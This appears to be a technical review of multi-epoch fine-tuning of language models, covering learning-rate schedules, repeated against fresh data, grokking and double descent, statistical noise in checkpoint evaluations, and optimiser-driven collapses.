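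Between epochs 4 and 16, the MATH-500 score fell only from 93.3% to 90.7%, while the LiveCodeBench score fell from 51.3% to 30.9%. A developer who trained on mathematics and checked the result only with an easy mathematics test like MATH-500 could have missed most of the decline.

Ren and colleagues didn't try the higher learning rate with decay, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from its interaction with a constant schedule. They describe the cause as a combination of a high rate, no decay and many epochs, and the four runs don't support a more specific conclusion.

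Some very long runs at a constant learning rate do still help, possibly because the rate is low for the training method. Ferraz and colleagues saw gains late in 50-epoch runs at a constant $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but they used LoRA, which tolerates much larger rates. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was about $10^{-3}$, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. By that standard, Ferraz and colleagues trained at a twentieth of the best LoRA rate. Ren and colleagues, who appear to have trained all the weights, used more than three times the best rate for full fine-tuning in their most aggressive run. The comparison is rough because the best rate also varies with the data and batch size, but it could explain why 50 epochs helped in Ferraz and colleagues' runs and sixteen did harm in Ren and colleagues'.

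### Fresh examples or more passes?

O'Neill and colleagues advise developers to add new examples and keep to about two epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many epochs on a small set of long reasoning data worked better than one epoch on a large set. The two groups measured different things, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

A developer who has room for 10,000 training examples, counting repeats, can make two passes over 5,000 examples or one pass over 10,000. O'Neill and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this kind, and the larger dataset gave a lower validation loss every time, by 16% on average. Moving from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss again in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. However, they trained for one, two or four epochs on each dataset, so the models given 15,000 examples must have had more training in total. This second result is therefore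 not a fair test of fresh against repeated data.

Judging by validation loss also makes repetition look worse than it is, because the loss can rise with extra passes even when the answers improve. If Kopiczko and colleagues had judged Olmo3-7B by its loss, they too would have recommended a single pass.

The kind of data probably matters as well. The average answer was about 1,000 tokens or shorter in three of the four business tasks, and about 3,000 in the fourth. One pass over long reasoning data is a weak baseline because it often leaves a model unable to finish its answers, but one pass over short customer-service replies may be a much stronger baseline.

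Ren and colleagues' runs on the same problems, with and without chains of thought, support this explanation. The table shows how much Qwen3-14B-Base improved at mathematics between half an epoch and eight epochs.

| Training answers | Test | Half an epoch | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | AIME 2024 | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Long reasoning | MATH-500 | 88.3% | 95.1% |
| Short solutions | AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 17.0% |
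| Short solutions | MATH-500 | 80.5% | 82.4% |

The model trained on short solutions made nearly all its gains in mathematics before the end of the first epoch. Training on short answers can keep helping for longer, as it did for the search agents trained on HotpotQA, which improved for about three epochs. But later epochs add less with short answers than with long reasoning.

New examples also help with reasoning, once the model has trained for enough epochs. Kopiczko et al. and Ren et al. both got better results from larger datasets when the number of epochs was fixed. A developer with reasoning data could find the number of epochs at which scores level off on a small set, then use any remaining budget to train on new examples.

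We don't yet know whether repetition would also give better answers than fresh data on the business tasks, because O'Neill and colleagues had too few test examples for the larger datasets to detect a moderate difference. Repeating the comparison between 5,000 and 10,000 examples with several hundred test cases would settle the question for those tasks. If the model must still follow general instructions, fresh data also avoids the decline in that ability that came with the later epochs.

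### Do larger models need fewer epochs?

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained language models from scratch for multiple epochs on fixed samples of web text. For a model of a given size, validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, whether the sample contained 10 million tokens or 100 million. On the same sample, larger models reached their minimum loss in fewer epochs.

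Part of the later rise in loss comes from errors that differ between models trained on the same data. Yang and colleagues averaged the predictions of several independently trained models, which made the rise smaller and delayed the minimum. They explain this with a much simpler type of model, for which the expected squared error of an average of $E$ models after training time $\tau$ is

$$L_E(\tau) = C_{\text{cross}}(\tau) + \frac{C_{\text{self}}(\tau) - C_{\text{cross}}(\tau)}{E}$$

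Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. Increasing $E$ doesn't reduce $C_{\text{cross}}$, which comes from errors the models share, but it shrinks the rest of the error. When the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples and the labels contain no noise, only the part that averaging reduces keeps growing late in training. Averaging therefore makes longer training less harmful. In the language-model experiments, four averaged models reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computation.

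Fine-tuning experiments give conflicting results on whether smaller or larger models overfit faster. O'Neill and colleagues found that the validation loss of Qwen3-1.7B rose faster than that of the 8-billion-parameter models. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with repeated data, Qwen3-4B memorised its data in fewer passes than Qwen3-8B and reached its best score sooner. Ruan and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models started with lower test perplexity, but it rose faster and ended higher than that of the smaller ones.

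Learning rates might explain some of this. Ruan and colleagues trained all three sizes at the same rates, although they found that larger models did better with lower rates, so the shared rates may have been too high for the largest model. But O'Neill and colleagues found almost the same best LoRA rate for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so this explanation is incomplete. The studies also used different data and ranges of model size, and only one of the models O'Neill and colleagues tested was small.

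Ren and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training four sizes of Qwen3 on the same long reasoning data, then measuring the loss and scoring the answers at successive checkpoints. The 14-billion-parameter model returned to about its original LiveCodeBench score after half an epoch. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter models took between two and four epochs to recover, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished below its starting score.

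The two middle-sized models may also have improved further with more training. Between epochs 6 and 8, the AIME score rose from 43.7% to 47.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 27.3% to 30.7% for the 4-billion-parameter one, while the largest model had levelled off. These increases are uncertain on such a small test, but they give no reason to train a smaller model for fewer epochs on long reasoning data.

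## Is this the same thing as grokking or double descent?

Two better-known phenomena also involve improvement after a network appears to have overfitted. In grokking, test accuracy stays low long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect, then rises, often abruptly. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again within one run. Most late gains in fine-tuning fit neither description, because they usually start from a useful level of performance, come largely before the model has memorised its data, and leave the validation loss high. A developer who mistakes a late gain for grokking might keep training a model with a flat score in the hope of a sudden jump.

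### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with about 400,000 weights outside their embeddings, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as the same. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no digits to use. It trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half.

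Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved before about 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to catch up. By these round figures, the rise began after at least 100 times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training data, and finished after at least 1,000 times as many. The paper's main text gives 1,000 as the factor for the *start* of the rise, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers in its graph's caption. Validation loss rose until about 100,000 steps, then fell again.

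With the paper's usual batches of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 epochs. A 50-epoch run would have ended after about 450 steps.

Such long delays appeared when the network had barely enough data to generalise. On a table of permutations, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, so removing three points would roughly triple it. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose together.

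Power and colleagues write that practitioners are used to seeing small improvements in validation accuracy after validation loss has stopped falling, and they contrast grokking with this more ordinary pattern. Many late gains in fine-tuning fit the ordinary pattern.

### Why a general solution can come so late

The leading explanation is that a network can fit the same training data either by memorising each answer separately, which is quick, or by learning the general rule, which takes longer. Once it has memorised the answers, the training loss is close to zero and does little to change the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them at every step. If the general rule produces the same answers with smaller weights, weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

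Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, observed this shift inside a one-layer transformer. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. The researchers found that the trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation, so a sum that reaches 113 returns to zero. It uses five rotation frequencies at once.

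Because they knew these frequencies, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how well each one did with the rotation method alone. They divided the run into three phases:

1. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs, and the rotation method played no part.
2. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation method took shape and the weights shrank. Training and test loss stayed flat.
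3. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared, and test loss suddenly fell.

The jump in accuracy thus came at the end of a gradual change that did not show in the training or test loss. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay and used no other regularisation, their networks did not grok.

### A delay that can be calculated

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the same sequence of events can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Suppose a model with 1,000 weights is trained on 100 examples. The examples constrain at most 100 directions in weight space, and gradient descent quickly fits the data by changing the weights along those directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 900, the weights keep their random starting values. These values don't affect predictions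 on the training examples but make predictions on new ones worse, and only weight decay removes them.

In the simplest case, the right answer to every input is zero. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the test loss after $t$ steps then shrinks in proportion to

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t} \approx e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$$

With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the values Xu and colleagues used in their experiments, reducing the test loss a hundredfold takes about 23,000 steps. Raising $\lambda$ to $10^{-3}$ cuts this to about 2,300. For small $\lambda$, weight decay hardly affects how fast the model fits its training data, so by changing $\lambda$ a developer can make the delay between fitting and generalising almost as long as they like, or remove it. Xu and colleagues also proved that, for any target the model can represent, the time to generalise has a lower bound that grows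 as $1/\lambda$.

This explanation doesn't carry over easily to fine-tuning. In the regression model, the weights that the data don't affect contain random noise, so shrinking them can only help, but in a pretrained model those weights contain much of what the model learned in pretraining.

Small neural networks follow a similar law. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained networks 293 times, mostly on modular arithmetic, and found that the delay between memorisation and generalisation was roughly inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. Once a network had memorised its training data, their formula could also predict how long the delay would be, with an average error of about 35%.

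Too much weight decay prevents a network from learning at all. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 90% with weight decay of 0.1, and none with weight decay of 1.0. Results can also vary widely between runs with the same settings. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained the same two-layer network from five random starting points. Four runs grokked, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked after 400,000.

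### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the most famous example of grokking, the division experiment by Power and colleagues, didn't use any. They left it out to show how late in training generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

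In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) suggest why grokking often fails without regularization. Once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates mainly scaled up the raw scores, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction, as in Soudry and colleagues' linear classifiers. Eventually the scores were so far apart that the computer rounded the loss on many examples to exactly zero, and learning stopped.

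Two experiments tested this explanation. The first replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly and so avoids the rounding. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. The second removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised without a long delay.

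The second result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the weights must shrink. Truong and colleagues present a proof that grokking requires the memorising solution to have larger weights than the general one, but the proof covers only training with regularisation, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes another route to grokking. In its setup, one input feature always indicates the right label but is very faint, while hundreds of stronger features are noise. The model quickly fits much of the training data using accidental patterns in the noise. It learns the faint feature much more slowly, and the time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the feature's strength. Test accuracy therefore rises late without weight decay, and if the feature is faint enough, even a small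 amount of decay stops the model from learning it.

Similar learning curves can have different causes, so a late rise in a fine-tuning score is weak evidence that the model has replaced memorised answers with a general rule.

### Double descent within one run

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs after giving some of the training images random wrong labels. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every training label, and then fell again. In some cases the final error was lower than the first minimum.

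Their explanation is that a network that can only just fit the training data has effectively one solution available, and forcing that solution to fit the wrong labels distorts everything else. With more training or more weights, many solutions fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new images.

The pattern depended on the size of the network. Medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data even by the end of training, had the classical U-shaped error curve, so stopping early was the right choice. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the data and improved throughout training.

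Label noise made all forms of double descent stronger. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) also attributes epoch-wise double descent to an interaction between noise in the data and the dynamics of training. This is relevant to language models because the variety of acceptable answers to a prompt acts somewhat like label noise. But the epoch-wise experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues used image classifiers. They also found double descent in the perplexity of translation models, but with increasing model size rather than longer training.

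The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions how much double descent matters in practice, because nobody would expect to see it when using early stopping. That objection is weaker for someone who is still deciding whether to stop early.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) proposes that competition between memorising and general solutions explains both grokking and double descent. Its double-descent experiments vary the size of a network that learns modular addition. The explanation may be right for tasks like this, which have a single exact rule to discover, but it may not apply to customer-service replies and most agent tasks, which have no such rule.

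### The nearest cases in language models

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of grokking in a language-like task in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and about 40,000 simple facts about them. They then trained from scratch a transformer roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 on these facts and many two-step conclusions from them. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, the model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

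Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on unseen conclusions had reached 9.2% at most. Accuracy on unseen conclusions approached 100% only after around 50 times as many steps. Based on a rough count of the training data, memorisation took about 23 epochs and generalisation took more than 1,100.

The general solution needs less storage here. The training set had 7.2 two-step conclusions for every simple fact, so a model that memorises everything must store 8.2 items per simple fact. A model that derives the conclusions in two steps needs at most two copies of each fact, one in its lower layers for the first step and one in its upper layers for the second. Wang and colleagues traced the computation through the network and found that the second step formed gradually during the long delay.

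At the higher ratio of 18 conclusions per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. The delay disappeared because memorising had become so much less efficient than learning the rule.

Wang and colleagues' model, which was trained from scratch, never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, even after two million steps. Ferraz and colleagues' household agents, however, made some of their clearest late gains on kinds of task absent from their demonstrations. Pretraining had already given them a good deal of knowledge about heating food and opening cabinets.

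In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar during ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested them every 100 steps on pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They split the pairs by whether the crucial phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text.

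For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first and on the unfamiliar ones 100 to 900 steps later. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a lag. But phrases that appear in web text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier even without direct exposure, and the random divisions don't rule this out.

The selection of patterns also matters. Muckatira and colleagues began with 67 sets of sentence pairs and kept the six with a measurable transition in the first 2,000 steps. One of the six showed no lag, and they excluded it from the main analysis.

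They are right to call their result only an *analogue* of grokking. In grokking, a model memorises its training set and generalises much later. These models had not memorised theirs, because pretraining repeats little of its text. Their accuracy on familiar phrases was still improving when accuracy on unfamiliar ones began to rise, so the result is closer to an ordinary lag between the two.

### How late gains compare

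The table compares typical cases, and there are exceptions in every column.

| | Grokking | Epoch-wise double descent | Late gains in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before the gain | Near chance | Already good at the first minimum | Usually well above chance |
| Training data fitted before the gain? | Yes, almost perfectly | About when the error peaks | Often not yet |
| Shape of the gain | Long plateau, then a rise that is often abrupt | Second fall, after a period of getting worse | Gradual, often largest in the first few epochs |
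| Held-out loss or error | Loss falls again | Error falls again | Loss usually stays high or keeps rising |
| Weight decay | Usually helps, not always necessary | Not part of the usual explanation | Not necessary |

The HotpotQA search agents differ from networks that grok in their starting accuracy. The agents already answered nearly half of the questions correctly at the usual loss minimum, whereas a network that has memorised half of a division table gets about 1% of the rest right by guessing.

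In grokking, a model improves on held-out data well after it has memorised its training data. Fine-tuning on long reasoning data differs mainly in that the gain comes earlier. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with repeated data, Olmo3-7B made 19.3 of its 21.7 points of improvement by eight epochs, before it had memorised its training answers. The runs with more epochs used fewer examples, so they don't rule out grokking on a fixed dataset, but they show no sign of it.

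Abruptness is a less reliable sign of grokking. The rise in Power and colleagues' graph looks steep because its step axis is logarithmic, but it lasted for up to 900,000 steps, about nine tenths of the run. Nanda and colleagues' network improved quickly relative to the whole run, but the mechanism behind the improvement had formed gradually.

Held-out loss is more informative. A network that has learned the rule for modular addition can give every correct answer a probability close to 1, and Nanda and colleagues' final network had a test loss of only 0.00000024. Validation loss on free-form text can't fall that far, because several wordings may be equally good, but it could still drop below its first minimum. In the fine-tuning runs with late gains, it generally kept rising instead.

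More training doesn't always bring a recovery, though fifty epochs may be too short to see one when grokking takes thousands. In Soudry and colleagues' image network, validation loss was still rising after 4,000 epochs while the error slowly fell.

Double descent also requires the held-out error to get worse before it improves again. In a late gain, two different measures move in opposite directions, and the task score doesn't have to fall. Ren and colleagues saw science and programming scores fall and recover while they trained on mathematics. That looks more like double descent, but the scores were lowest during the first epoch, before the model had seen any example twice, so the low point can't mark where the model had just managed to fit its data.

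Late gains don't require weight decay, since neither the 50-epoch agent runs nor the hyperfitting runs used it. Even fine-tuning runs that do use weight decay may be too short for it to have much effect. At each step, decay shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. In Wang and colleagues' experiment that fraction is one in 100,000, so 700,000 steps would reduce a weight that received no other updates to about a thousandth of its original size. With the same decay setting, a fine-tuning run of 640 updates at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ would shrink such a weight by 0.3%.

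With late gains, as with grokking, a patience rule based on validation loss would stop the run too soon. The two may also share a mechanism, the growth of confidence that Prieto and colleagues found, because it raises the loss on wrong answers and can slow more useful learning. Fine-tuning a language model with Prieto and colleagues' modified updates would test this. If the task score then peaked in fewer epochs and validation loss rose less, late gains and grokking would probably involve the same process.

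"Generalisation after overfitting" describes two different situations. In grokking, the network has fitted its training data but still fails on nearly everything else. In most late gains, the model is already competent and only its validation loss suggests overfitting. The 50-epoch agent runs are the least certain case, because it is unclear whether the agents had memorised their demonstrations before the later improvements. But their success kept improving over many checkpoints, so these runs give a developer no reason to expect a sudden jump from a score that has been flat for several epochs.

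## Why does performance sometimes drop sharply at one checkpoint?

A model's score can fall by ten points between neighbouring checkpoints even if the model is no worse. Small test sets make this fairly likely, so a developer should rule out chance before looking for a fault in the training. Real drops also happen. In some fine-tuning runs, models stopped producing usable answers within a few updates, and some later recovered.

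### Could the drop be chance?

Ferraz and colleagues saw sharp drops at certain checkpoints in their 50-epoch runs with household agents. The ALFWorld test set had 73 easy and 61 hard tasks, which are a small sample of the tasks an agent could face. A checkpoint that would complete half of all possible hard tasks might complete 26 or 35 of these 61. The standard error measures the typical size of such deviations. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, it is

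$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, this gives a standard error of 6.4 percentage points for the hard tasks and 5.9 for the easy ones. If two checkpoints were each tested on a different set of 61 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 9 points, so a drop of 10 points would not be unusual.

Checkpoints normally face the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. A task that both checkpoints complete, or both fail, says nothing about which is better. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the tasks and their success rates differ by $\Delta$, the standard error of the difference is

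$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The approximation works when $\Delta^2$ is much smaller than $d$.

The same fall can therefore be strong or weak evidence that a checkpoint is worse than the one before it. The table shows three ways for a checkpoint to complete six fewer of the 61 hard tasks than the previous one, a fall of 9.8 points. The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the two checkpoints are equally good. It is calculated with an exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each task that only one of the checkpoints completes as a coin toss.

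| Tasks lost | Tasks gained | Approximate standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4.0 points | 3% |
| 9 | 3 | 5.7 points | 15% |
| 15 | 9 | 8.0 points | 31% |

Ferraz and colleagues used paired tests for their main comparisons between methods. In one comparison, two methods differed by 13.1 points on the hard ALFWorld tasks, but the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to +31.1.

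A long run also offers many chances to see a fall. With eleven checkpoints, there are ten steps between neighbours. If each difference has a standard error of 5.7 points, the chance of at least one fall of 9.8 points or more is roughly one in three, even if the model never changes in quality. (This treats the ten steps as independent, which is only approximately true.)

These formulas also have limits. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against error bars based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact test avoids that problem but still assumes the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors can more than triple after allowing for groups of related questions. For most of their results, Ferraz and colleagues used a ScienceWorld subset of 64 hard episodes, which are variations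 of only 13 tasks. A checkpoint that can no longer grow a plant may fail all five versions of that task.

### Two sources of noise

A checkpoint may also score differently when it is tested again on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

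Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of a single score. For 61 tasks and a success rate near 50%, that is 6.4 points, so a drop would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Neighbouring checkpoints may pass and fail the same tasks more often than the models Wang compared, and then a smaller drop would be enough.

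Prediction noise, the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question, was typically the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference reliably, or by 8 points for a paired test. Averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

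Wang also averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints to compare two training runs more precisely. Here, averaging would hide a sudden drop. Testing the suspect checkpoint several times reduces the noise without hiding the drop.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove all prediction noise. Ferraz and colleagues used it, but the random seed still affected where ALFWorld placed some objects, so repeating a test could give a different result.

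### Small errors over many steps

A small change in the model can cause a real, sharp drop in performance. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the others, its success rate is $r^{20}$. When $r$ falls from 99% to 96%, the success rate falls from 82% to 44%. With 50 steps, the same change in $r$ lowers the success rate from 61% to 13%.

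As with long written answers, the validation loss might barely change. If each action were a single token with probability $r$, the average loss would rise only from 0.010 to 0.041.

Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which softens the effect. If the agent in the 20-step example could undo half of its errors without penalty, its success rate would fall from 90% to 67% instead. But an agent can also lose the ability to recover, for example by repeating a useless action until it runs out of moves.

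A single repeated mistake can also make a model fail many tasks at once. If a checkpoint goes to the wrong appliance whenever it has to heat something, it may fail nearly every heating task in ALFWorld while doing as well as earlier checkpoints on the rest.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied this kind of instability in agents trained to copy an expert's actions, whose reward oscillated between nearby checkpoints. Each weight update uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is slightly random, and the agent's own actions then amplify the resulting errors. The paper also discusses earlier work by Sandler and colleagues, who found that lowering the learning rate has much the same effect as averaging the weights from successive updates. A constant rate, like the one Ferraz and colleagues used, does not provide this smoothing.

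### Answers that never end

A model can also score badly because its output is in the wrong format, even if it still knows how to do the task. A mathematics benchmark may count an answer only if the final number appears in a certain place, and a text environment may accept only actions that match its templates. If a checkpoint starts adding a sentence of explanation to every action, its success rate could fall to zero.

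O'Neill and colleagues left four runs out of their comparison of loss and quality because the models never stopped writing. All four were on the "docs" task, and the judge failed on more than 20% of the models' answers. The paper gives the learning rate of these runs as $10^{-3}$, which it also recommends for LoRA in general. If that figure is right, a rate that works well in most runs can still cause a few to fail badly. These were failures of final checkpoints, so they don't show when in training the problem began.

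A model can fail like this even when its validation loss is low. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Flan-T5 in successive stages. After the second stage, the largest model could no longer generate proper answers, yet its evaluation loss was 1.642, lower than the 1.776 and 1.916 of the two smaller models, whose answers were fine. Teacher forcing hides this kind of failure because the model predicts each token from the reference text, never from its own output. The paper gives the learning rate as a likely cause, since the smaller models had trained at proportionally lower rates.

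The large model recovered completely in the third stage, when training continued on a mixture of English and Hindi dialogue. By the end, its scores were similar to those of the smaller models. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of its abilities at the bad checkpoint.

### How the optimiser can overshoot

Training itself can also push the weights too far. Most fine-tuning runs use Adam or its variant AdamW, which set a separate step size for each weight. The gradient $g_t$ measures how steeply the loss changes with that weight at update $t$. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and each update moves both averages part of the way towards the newest values:

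$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Apart from a correction that matters mainly at the start of training, the weight then changes as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ reduces the step size for weights with large gradients. But with the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m_t$ mostly reflects the last ten or so updates, while $v_t$ reflects roughly the last thousand.

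Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then rises to 0.1 and stays there. Ten updates later, $m_t$ is almost seven times its old value, but $\sqrt{v_t}$ has grown by only about 40%. Each step is now nearly five times as large as before, just when the loss has become steeper. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, $v_t$ would grow faster, and the steps would be only about twice as large as before.

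Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, identify this lag as a cause of loss spikes, in which the training loss suddenly rises and then falls back. Their simplest example has a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at zero. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$ at each step. If $\eta$ is above 2, each step overshoots zero and leaves the weight further from zero than before.

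With Adam, the quantity that matters is $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$. As the weight approaches zero, its gradients shrink, and so does $v_t$. The effective step size therefore grows even if the learning rate is constant. The running average $m_t$ raises the safe limit from 2 to

$$2 \times \frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} = 38$$

In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, the loss spiked when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reached about 38, whatever the learning rate.

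Once the weight starts to overshoot, its gradients grow again. This should raise $v_t$ and shrink the steps, but at first the new squared gradients are still smaller than the old average, so $v_t$ keeps falling. The instability then lasts long enough to produce a spike. Bai and colleagues found the same mechanism in larger networks, including transformers, and reduced the spikes by lowering $\beta_2$.

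This suggests a risk late in long fine-tuning runs. As a model memorises its training answers, its gradients tend to shrink, so Adam's effective steps may grow unless a decaying learning rate counteracts this. A checkpoint saved during a spike could score badly even though its neighbours are fine. But Bai and colleagues did not study fine-tuning specifically, so this is only a plausible explanation for a late drop.

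O'Neill and colleagues tested schedules more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one epoch at either a constant or a decaying learning rate. At $10^{-4}$, the constant rate gave a slightly lower validation loss than the decaying rate. At $3 \times 10^{-3}$, the constant-rate runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at their best checkpoint. Even an increase of 1.7 means that the typical probability of a reference token fell by more than 80%.

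Ferraz and colleagues also used a constant rate with LoRA, but at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, only a sixtieth of the rate that caused those failures. Their LoRA settings multiplied the added matrices by a factor four times as large, which offsets only part of that difference. Too high a learning rate is therefore unlikely to have caused the ALFWorld drops. However, one-epoch runs can't show what a low constant rate does after 50 epochs.

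### Robot models that collapsed

In 2021, Mosbach and colleagues studied fine-tuning runs in which BERT, an earlier language model, failed to learn its task, and traced the failures to vanishing gradients. Newer failures are more varied.

In *FlowEval*, Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that control a simulated robot from images and written instructions. They used 17 manipulation tasks, with separate runs on 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations of each task. The table shows how many runs ended in what they call persistent or sudden performance collapse.

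| Model | Demonstrations per task | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5 | 150 | 1 of 17 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 500 | 5 of 17 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 50, 150 and 500 | 0 of 51 |
| Pi-0.5, base version | 50, 150 and 500 | 1 of 51 |
| Pi-0.5, already trained on similar tasks | 50, 150 and 500 | 2 of 51 |

Too much repetition is an unlikely cause. Every GR00T-N1.5 run had 30,000 updates, so the runs with 500 demonstrations passed over their data fewer times than the others. The extra demonstrations may not have done any harm, since the difference between one and five failures in 17 runs could be chance. The single collapse with 150 demonstrations was on a task that had no collapse with 500.

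The GR00T-N1.5 runs had loss spikes at around update 5,000, which suggests a problem with the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues write that the learning-rate schedule levelled off at that point, but their listed settings would end the warm-up, when the learning rate initially rises, at update 1,500.

The Pi-0.5 runs were more stable than the GR00T runs. They used a quarter of GR00T's peak learning rate, a limit on the size of the gradient, and a running average of the weights. Any of these could have helped, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what made the Pi-0.5 runs more stable.

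### Collapse and recovery within ten updates

The record of a collapse is clearer for speech-recognition models because researchers tested them after nearly every update. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that combine a speech encoder with a language model. They trained on 250,000 recordings of five Chinese dialects for a single epoch of 391 updates, with a constant learning rate and no warm-up. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript.

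At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the error rate of all three models rose sharply within the first few updates. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered and went on to learn the dialects, but MiMo-Audio never recovered properly. At $10^{-3}$, none of the models returned to its original performance. At $10^{-5}$, FireRed-LLM improved smoothly and the other two got only slightly worse before improving.

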